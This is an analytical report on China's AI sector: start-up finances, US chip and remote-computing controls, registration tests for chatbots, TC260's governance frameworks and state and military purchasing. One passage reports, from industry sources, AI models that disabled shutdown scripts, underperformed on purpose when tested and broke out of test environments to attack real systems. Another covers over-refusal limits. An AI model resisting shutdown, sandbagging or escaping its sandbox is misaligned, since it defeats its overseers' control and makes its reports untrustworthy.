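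The two listed start-ups are much smaller still. In 2024 Zhipu's revenue was $44.4 million and MiniMax's was $30.5 million, while OpenAI's was reportedly $3.7 billion, according to Asia Tech Review's *China's top AI startups aren't making much money at all*. Together the two had about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. Chinese labs have grown fast since then. After releasing Kimi K2.5, Moonshot reportedly took in more in February 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026).

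The largest American cloud companies are expected to spend several times as much as China's leading technology companies on data centres, chips and other capital equipment. The rating agency Moody's expects the Chinese companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, and the six largest American ones to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 alone, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026). Moody's also expects the Chinese companies to have to borrow more, because they have less revenue to draw on. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports that Alibaba has promised 380 billion yuan over three years and that ByteDance is planning to spend up to $70 billion. None of these figures measures computing power directly, since Chinese companies cannot freely buy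 the chips that American ones use.

Start-up funding is more lopsided. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, 185% more than a year earlier, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter* (2026). In the same period, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI alone raised about $172 billion, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. This comparison combines two datasets that use different methods, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

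AI companies in China raised more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so a shortage of willing investors does not explain the gap. A Fosun Capital executive quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* said investors had lost much of their power to negotiate terms.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China has two other advantages, a protected home market and vast production capacity. Strong demand at home lets companies lower their costs, pay for research and justify larger investments. The argument is more convincing for equipment makers than for the start-ups. MiniMax earned only $46 million in mainland China in half a year, and the protected market is full of Chinese competitors.

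### Prices

According to the newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026), DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in Chinese API prices in 2024. Chinese models were still far cheaper than American ones in early 2026. In February, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, about 33 times the 42 cents DeepSeek charged for V3.2-Exp, according to *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. The models were not equally good, so the ratio exaggerates what a customer would save on the same work.

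Prices then went up. Demand for computing power in China has exceeded supply since February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). By the end of August, Zhipu's average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, while customers' use of its platform had grown more than fortyfold. The company also released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, and claims that the cheaper model is better. Customers can therefore get an earlier model's quality for less, even if they would pay more for the newest model.

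### Why a developer gives its model away

A shortage of both chips and customers helps explain why a company that loses this much money would publish its model weights.

A start-up with few chips cannot serve millions of foreign users from its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, cloud companies and customers can run the model on chips they already have, at their own expense. A bank that would never send its data to a Chinese company can run the model on its own machines. The developer earns nothing from this use, but it would probably have earned nothing from those customers anyway. BOFIT (2026), a weekly review from the Bank of Finland, cites a Brookings commentary that similarly attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency and gaining users to export restrictions and tight financing.

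The free copies work as advertising. Engineers and investors can test the model themselves, which helps a young company recruit and raise money. Some users later pay for the official service, because a very large model is hard to run well or because they want the latest version.

Zhipu tells its shareholders that wide distribution is also needed to get feedback from real tasks. This argument is weaker, because a copy on a private server sends nothing back to Zhipu. The useful data comes from the company's own platform, which had 7.4 million users by the end of August.

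Reputation may also matter less than developers think. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu put it on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode as "Ox-Alpha", without revealing who had made it. Zhipu says it became the most used model on both within a week.

Openness costs a developer most when another host sells the same model for less. According to Zhipu's accounts, its cloud business took in 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and cost 622 million to run. A rival host with the same running costs could charge about a quarter less and still break even, because it would not have to pay for Zhipu's 2.13 billion yuan of research. Licences offer some protection, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required large commercial users to credit the model.

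So far, rival hosts have not stopped Zhipu from doubling its prices. One likely reason is that they also need chips, which are scarce. This protection would weaken if computing power became plentiful. Another likely reason is that Zhipu released six versions of GLM in about eleven months, so a host that copies one soon has an outdated product.

Alibaba is in a different position because it sells cloud computing and earns money when a business runs a free Qwen model on its servers. It gains from having many people build on its open models, but it has little reason to let competing clouds sell its best one. This fits its decision to keep Qwen4-Max Preview closed. Beijing was also working out its policy on model exports in 2026, which may have influenced the decision.

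### Chip controls and rented computing

The United States has tightened its chip controls in stages since October 2022. In 2023 it acted to stop Chinese companies from ordering Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates. Many of these companies then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

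Renting computing capacity was legal for years. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover such services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. By May 2025 the bureau was treating the supply of advanced chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign. It also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

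The United States has also loosened some export controls. In January 2026, it began reviewing exports of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

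The November 2026 rule restricted chip rental directly. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, Zhipu runs its models on more than 100,000 domestic chips, though each is probably much less powerful.

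The details of the rule close several ways round it:

- Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a job across connected sites.
- A subsidiary abroad counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
- The rule also covers a foreign company that rents computing power to train models for Chinese ones, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
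- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence.

Recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social networks use are exempt. Going by these descriptions, a laboratory could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, which would suit experiments better than a large training run.

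Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that whether the rule works will depend on enforcement. He points to a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

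### Training, testing and the move to Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went into other work, such as experiments. A laboratory with too few chips may therefore still finish a large model but try out far fewer ideas on the way. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, far more than the $141 million Epoch gives for MiniMax.

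Chinese chips have made the most progress in running finished models. Zhipu says its cost per token on domestic chips is now comparable to that on mainstream imported chips, at least for coding. It names memory capacity and bandwidth as the main technical limits. These are the company's own claims to its shareholders, but the fall in running costs is consistent with its improved cloud margin.

Training is harder, and developers have mostly preferred Nvidia chips for it, though there are signs of change. Meituan, the delivery company, claims to have trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. Chinese chip makers are benefiting. Moore Threads' revenue grew 147%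 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

Start-ups are also building more computing capacity of their own. Epoch AI found in its study of job postings that DeepSeek has advertised for staff to run a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Moonshot has advertised for someone to combine rented cloud computing with its own data centres.

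### The distillation dispute

Training on a stronger model's answers may be much cheaper than experimenting to find out how to produce equally good ones. American developers forbid competitors from using their models this way.

Before its larger complaint of September 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun working together to counter the practice.

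The counts of accounts and exchanges, even if accurate, do not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Developers have other sources of training data. Zhipu, for example, describes a process in which one model writes solutions, another checks them, and the company runs the code to see whether it works. If American companies manage to block distillation and Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, the practice mattered less than Anthropic suggests. The new limits on chips would complicate this test, because they took effect at about the same time.

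### Do the controls slow the laboratories or bind them to the state?

Some of the evidence that controls slow Chinese developers comes from people in the industry. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told the news agency AFP that the chip rule and the action against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia expected acute pressure on training and data centre construction. One example is the expected delay to Moonshot's Kimi K4. Companies that build applications on existing models have felt little effect, because few of them train their own.

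Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, accepts that export controls have raised costs and preserved part of the American lead, but argues that they also strengthen Beijing's influence over the developers. Controls make foreign chips scarce, so companies need domestic ones. Local governments subsidise domestic computing, which makes companies depend on state support and gives them a reason to follow state priorities. The companies then look for new capabilities wherever they can, including through distillation, and Washington responds with more controls.

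The subsidies he describes favour Chinese chips. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% if it does not. Hangzhou refunds 30% and 20% respectively. Companies also adapt their software to the chips they use, which makes switching chips later expensive.

The sums are small for the leading laboratories, however. The Beijing zone caps its refund at 20 million yuan per company, less than 1% of what Zhipu spent on research in half a year. Sun's claim that Chinese AI companies depend on revenue from government bodies and state enterprises does not fit MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, and Zhipu has moved away from installation work for public institutions. His argument probably applies better to smaller companies, for which a voucher can pay a significant part of the computing bill.

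DeepSeek's fundraising gives the argument some support. Liang Wenfeng reportedly decided to take outside money after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026, because he concluded that matching it would take far more data and computing power. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) presents this as a result of American pressure, but the reported trigger was a competitor's model, not an export rule. The need for computing power did lead DeepSeek to state-linked investors in its second round, although most of them received no vote.

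Sun accepts that his theory would not hold if domestic chips became too weak to train competitive models, because dependence on them would then produce failure rather than loyalty. Start-ups would also face a difficulty if domestic chips were good enough. Huawei and Alibaba both build their own models, so a laboratory that gave up Nvidia for their chips would rely on a competitor for its most important supply.

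## Laws, plans and standards: what the state asks of developers

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Under its New Generation AI Development Plan, the core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The State Council also wanted the first AI laws, ethical norms and a system for assessing safety by 2025.

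The plan is now mainly of historical interest. All five independent start-ups were founded in 2019 or later, so nobody could have picked them out in 2017.

### From building AI to using it

In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets a target "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The document does not define the rate, which could mean the share of companies that have bought an AI tool, of people who use one or of devices that contain one. Officials will therefore find it easy to report success in ways that outsiders will struggle to check.

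Chinese leaders have domestic reasons to want fast adoption of AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, mention persistent deflationary pressure and an ageing population among the problems AI could help solve.

AI Plus mainly brings developers customers. It does not require any company to reach a given capability by a given date. Its target of 90% adoption also favours cheap models that are good enough for office and factory work over one expensive frontier model. The chip shortage was already pushing Chinese developers towards cheaper models.

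The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues in the same direction. The Party's Central Committee published its recommendations for the plan in October 2025, and the national legislature approved the plan in March 2026. The Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus and, in the same passage, for stronger AI governance and better laws and ethical rules. Five-year plans are instructions to officials, and they affect companies only when officials turn them into grants, contracts or rules.

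### Why local officials help developers

Cities and provinces carry out much of the state's AI policy. Superiors judge local officials on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and an AI company can help with the first three. It employs well-paid engineers, may eventually pay a lot of tax, and gives a mayor evidence of innovation to show visitors from Beijing. Political scientists disagree about how much promotion depends on economic results compared with personal ties, but an official takes little risk by backing a technology that the State Council has endorsed.

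Cities usually help by making computing power cheaper. Besides the refunds in Beijing and Hangzhou, Shanghai announced vouchers in July 2025 worth 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for the use of models and 100 million for training data. A city can also offer things that are hard to buy, such as access to hospital records, the use of public roads for driverless cars, or the city government as a first customer.

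These incentives reward officials for starting projects, whether or not anyone needs them. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. A developer gains from the duplication because it can make cities compete for it, but a half-empty data centre with unsuitable chips does little to help it build its next model.

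Concern for stability can make local officials more cautious about promoting AI. An official who gets local factories to adopt AI quickly may have to deal with workers the factories no longer need, and a chatbot scandal at a company the city has sponsored would be embarrassing. The content rules leave local officials much less room to promote AI, because the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision on public chatbots.

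### Taking a chatbot through registration

The main law for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. It applies to services for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that build models for research or use them only internally. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase officials can apply to almost any chatbot open to the public.

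The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The company decides which route it needs. A developer with its own model needs full registration. An app that only calls a model already on the CAC's list can usually go through a lighter procedure with the provincial internet office.
2. It checks its training data, writes a bank of test questions and tests the model, either by itself or with a testing firm.
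3. It sends the provincial office its assessment report, together with its user agreement, the rules it gave to data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
4. The provincial office reviews the file and tries out the service, then passes the case to the national CAC, which carries out its own review and can ask for changes.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch.

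By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services, and provincial offices had approved another 105 apps through a lighter process. The process is slow and costly for a small company, but it has not limited the market to a few favoured firms.

### The test and its pass marks

The measures contain no pass marks. TC260 supplied them in a technical document in February 2024. According to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that document already defined an acceptable answer as one free of 31 listed risks. A revised version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became a national standard and took effect on November 1, 2025. Its GB/T code marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But its introduction says that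 it supports registration, and a company that ignored it would have trouble showing the CAC that its service was safe.

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values", from subversion of state power and separatism to terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
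- Seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly for services such as medical advice or financial information.

The political items are older than generative AI. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the prohibitions in an earlier draft generally followed China's 2019 rules on online content.

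A company must write at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. It also needs two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. It must update all three sets every month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week.

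The assessor then draws random samples.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
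| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a start-up has trained a text chatbot on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and reject 130, a pass rate of 96.75%. Its software scans 5 million and flags 80,000, a pass rate of 98.4%. The staff then ask the chatbot 1,000 test questions and find 72 bad answers, a pass rate of 92.8%. On a second sample of 1,000 questions, the software finds 85 bad answers, a pass rate of 91.5%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%.

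The chatbot has passed everything so far, but it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer. That is 7%, and the limit is 5%, or 15 questions, so it fails this part of the assessment for being too cautious. The start-up has to retrain it to answer at least six more of those questions and no more than three more of the forbidden ones.

The limit on refusals stops a developer from blocking every delicate subject. The questions a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which affects its answers in ways researchers can test.

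The pass marks are less demanding than they look. The company writes the questions, so it can influence how hard they are. The assessor also averages the results across all the risks, so a chatbot can fail completely on one risk and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that got every one wrong would lose only 2.5 of the 10 percentage points it is allowed to lose. It could also answer all the separatism questions that it should refuse, about 12 in a sample of 300, and still pass by refusing the other 96%. The CAC would surely reject such a chatbot, so the agency's own review probably matters more than the published pass marks.

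Some of the other requirements seem almost impossible to meet. For example, the assessor checks at least 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information. Everyone it identifies must have consented to its use, unless the law provides another ground for using the data. Strict compliance for a model trained on billions of web pages would mean tracing a very large number of people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so often.

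Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei are among the 41 organisations that drafted the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The developers' engineers could tell officials which tests were practical, but they could also argue for tests that their own models would pass.

### How the 2023 rules became softer

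The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version followed in July.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final version of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Could extend to research and development | Exempts research and use that does not serve the public |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
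| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers retrain the model within three months | Providers retrain the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real names | No such rule |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own |
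| Political content | Must reflect socialist core values | Must uphold socialist core values |

Concern for economic growth seems to have prompted several of the changes between the draft and the final version. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version, including the planning, science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote technology. They added an article that gives development and security equal weight, and others that encourage work on chips and shared computing power. At the time, China's economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic, and its developers were well behind OpenAI.

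Some of the changes need no such explanation. The draft required a language model's output to be true, which no developer in any country could guarantee, so it would have made every chatbot illegal. Even a regulator who cared only about control would have had to rewrite that clause once engineers explained the problem.

The last row of the table is better evidence of Beijing's priorities. Officials gave way on deadlines, fines and real names but kept the political requirement, even though it also costs developers money. They seem to have treated control of content as essential and adjusted the other duties so that companies could still launch products.

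### Rules since 2023

Later rules have mostly dealt with one problem at a time. Since September 1, 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated text, images, audio and video a label that people can see or hear, and add another to the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check the metadata for this label and warn users when they find one. The labelling rules come with a mandatory national standard, while the standard for chatbots is only recommended.

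The national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is the first provision on AI in a national law in this field, but it gives developers hardly any specific duties.

Rules on human-like companions took effect in July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form an emotional relationship with the user. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. These concerns are close to those of Western lawmakers and have little to do with political control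 or AI catastrophe.

Agents are the newest subject. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should still make the final decision. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory standard for agent safety. If they finish it, companies will have to follow a standard on loss of control, which had previously been covered in advisory documents. Beijing worked separately on rules for exporting models.

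### The general AI law that has not come

The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In its 2025 plan, it replaced the draft law with a looser promise to work on legislation for the healthy development of AI.

Legal scholars have continued to write their own draft AI laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023. It would require developers to get a permit for risky AI activities on a "negative list" and only to file a notice for other activities. Another group, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a competing draft in March 2024. Zhang is also listed as a drafter of the chatbot standard, so scholars influence the technical rules even without an official law to draft. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered expert draft laws again in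 October 2026.

The delay is most likely because officials see little need to hurry. They already have the CAC's measures, and they can change a standard much faster than a law. A general law would also force them to decide questions that ministries now leave open, such as who pays when an agent causes damage and which agency has final authority. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written in 2025, says the government had grown more cautious about AI legislation while academics kept debating it with limited effect. On this account, the CAC kept its influence through TC260 and its yearly framework instead of new binding rules.

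The delay gives developers more time but somewhat less certainty. Under a permit system, they would at least know in advance which products needed approval.

### The governance framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. The framework, which is not binding in any version, lists the risks of AI and pairs them with technical and administrative remedies.

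TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) described itself as a way to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It covered problems such as biased data, leaks of personal information and deepfakes, and mentioned more distant ones only briefly. For example, it referred vaguely to AI changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, kept the overall structure but divided the risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The drafters proposed grading an AI system by how capable it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

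Sheehan and Singer consider its discussion of open-weight models the first authoritative Chinese account of their risks. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that others build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own ends. The only proposed remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread, which would not stop a criminal who already had the weights.

The drafters now bluntly predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The State Council had set its 70% adoption target only weeks before. Officials were promoting a technology that their own experts expected to put people out of work.

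Version 2.0 also treated catastrophic risks more seriously. It warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. It recommended emergency shutdown mechanisms in case people lose control of AI. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with the principle that humans should keep the final decision. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

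The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on September 14, 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with companies, a research academy and one of the CAC's technical centres, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its main additions concern software agents, robots and AI that carries out cyberattacks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss of control much more concretely than earlier versions did. It lists models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It cites industry reports for these cases, not experiments by TC260. The preface adds that models have begun to improve themselves, and that people could become unable to foresee how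 fast or in what direction AI will progress. The framework also calls for work on shared international principles for catastrophic AI risks.

A separate appendix sets out controls for agents, from design to retirement. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve its riskiest actions, and the operator should cancel its credentials when the agent is retired. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages staff from hiring to departure.

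Version 3.0 criticizes both open and closed models. It says that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In a closed model, one company designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. Because it criticizes both kinds, version 3.0 makes only a partial case against publishing weights. The comparison also suits China, whose developers compete largely through open models.

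The same list of risks includes foreign export controls. It classifies deliberate cuts to chip and software supplies by "individual countries" as a safety risk inherent in AI, in the same chapter as hallucination and biased data. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it is broad enough to include such cuts, although the classification looks like a category mistake in English.

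Version 3.0 still describes promoting innovation as the first task. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision and may get some relief from liability.

### How advice becomes a rule

A framework without legal force can still affect developers through the standards that follow it. Sheehan and Singer report that four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and that some of the labelling standards on the list were in force by October 2025. They also report that ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

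There may also be a shorter route. OhmyNews reports that the CAC refers to version 3.0 when it assesses services for registration, and that agents that can use other software face a stricter review than chatbots that only write text. The article cites no rule or official for either claim, so both are best treated as unconfirmed.

Most of the risks that have gone through this process are not catastrophic ones. The chatbot standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that resist control, although its items on terrorism and national security could cover some requests for help with an attack. Sheehan and Singer similarly find that controlling political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial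 Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that "safety" in a draft companion standard for training data includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

A developer that did only the minimum required would therefore put far more work into how its models answer political questions than into their dangerous capabilities. The mandatory agent standard could change that, depending on what it requires and how officials test compliance.

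### Enforcement

Readers can learn almost nothing from the law and the standard about how strictly officials apply them. The CAC lists the services it has approved, but does not publish which ones it rejected or how the approved ones scored. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a 90% pass rate is a hurdle or a formality.

A developer is supposed to reassess its model after each important update, and Zhipu releases a new version of GLM about every two months. Under the standard, each company organises these reassessments in-house. It is unknown whether the CAC looks at the results every time.

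After the release of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Under the chatbot standard, companies are already supposed to check their models for backdoors, so if Wang is right, many of them have been certifying the results of a check that few people in China know how to do properly.

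Enforcement is easier to see against small offenders. In June 2025 the CAC announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Large developers have more to lose from public punishment, but they also have more contact with the regulator, which can settle problems with them privately.

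## Contracts and restriction lists: the state and the military as customers

Chinese public bodies publish two main kinds of purchasing document. A tender describes what the buyer wants and invites bids, so it is evidence of demand. An award notice names the winner and often the price, which is evidence of a sale but doesn't prove that the supplier delivered a working system. The company that trained the model may not appear in either document, because the winning bidder can be a software firm that builds on another company's model.

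### Zhipu's state customers

By June 2025, more than 8,000 institutions, including private companies and public bodies, had used Zhipu's models. For example, Zhipu developed models that monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times for city transport authorities.

The Edge Singapore reports that backing from Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer their own customised systems to a public cloud. If so, the government funds' small shareholdings helped Zhipu more by reassuring other state buyers than by providing cash. This is hard to check, because award notices do not give the buyer's reasons.

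Most of the 8,000 institutions must have paid very little. Zhipu's revenue from the start of 2022 to June 2025 was 685 million yuan, an average of about 86,000 yuan per institution. A few large installations and thousands of small accounts would produce that average.

State customers also seem to matter less to Zhipu than before. Its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines fell from about 162 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to at most 129 million a year later (both calculated from Zhipu's accounts). Some public bodies may have moved to its cloud service instead.

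### What civilian offices buy

The whole civilian government market was still small in 2024. The research firm IDC put it at 2.08 billion yuan and ranked Baidu first among platform suppliers, according to a promotional article about Baidu on the news site Huanqiu. In a development zone in Beijing, Baidu's system uses more than fifty video recognition algorithms to spot things such as unlicensed taxis and street vendors, and it also warns officials about flood water.

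Shanghai's 12345 hotline, which residents call with complaints and questions, has sought models that help operators draft work orders, as well as analysis that detects social trends and gives early warning of risks. The same contract can get callers faster answers and give the government a better view of discontent.

Developers market their products to meet this demand. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a sales presentation on a provincial government website, lists four uses for large models in government: answering questions from the public, inspection and law enforcement, office work such as drafting, and decision support.

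Official guidelines now tell government bodies to pool their deployment of large models, according to CAICT's *数字政府建设发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025). The wider aim is to avoid waste and vanity projects. Pooling should lead to fewer, larger contracts, which would probably suit companies with their own clouds, such as Alibaba and Baidu, better than start-ups. Government bodies can also avoid paying any developer by running an open-weight model.

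### Award notices from the Chinese military

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by the Georgetown research centre CSET, is the largest public study of military purchases. It covers 2,857 AI-related award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

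"Military-civil fusion" is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. McFaul and colleagues assessed how far it had gone by examining the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts. They called companies that do not report state ownership "nontraditional vendors".

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Value of priced contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
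| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9m | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8m | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4m | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But they received about 26% of the money, against 63% for state-owned enterprises (calculated from the table). Private companies appear to be entering defence work in large numbers, but the established state suppliers still get the large contracts.

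"Nontraditional" vendors can still have state money. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a combat drone and has received large investments from two regional governments. Moonshot would probably also fit the definition, despite the eighteen government bodies behind its shareholders.

The private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe in detail make drones, satellite software, speech recognition and combat simulations. None of them is among the five independent start-ups. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system. Its former parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its shares in the firm in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners.

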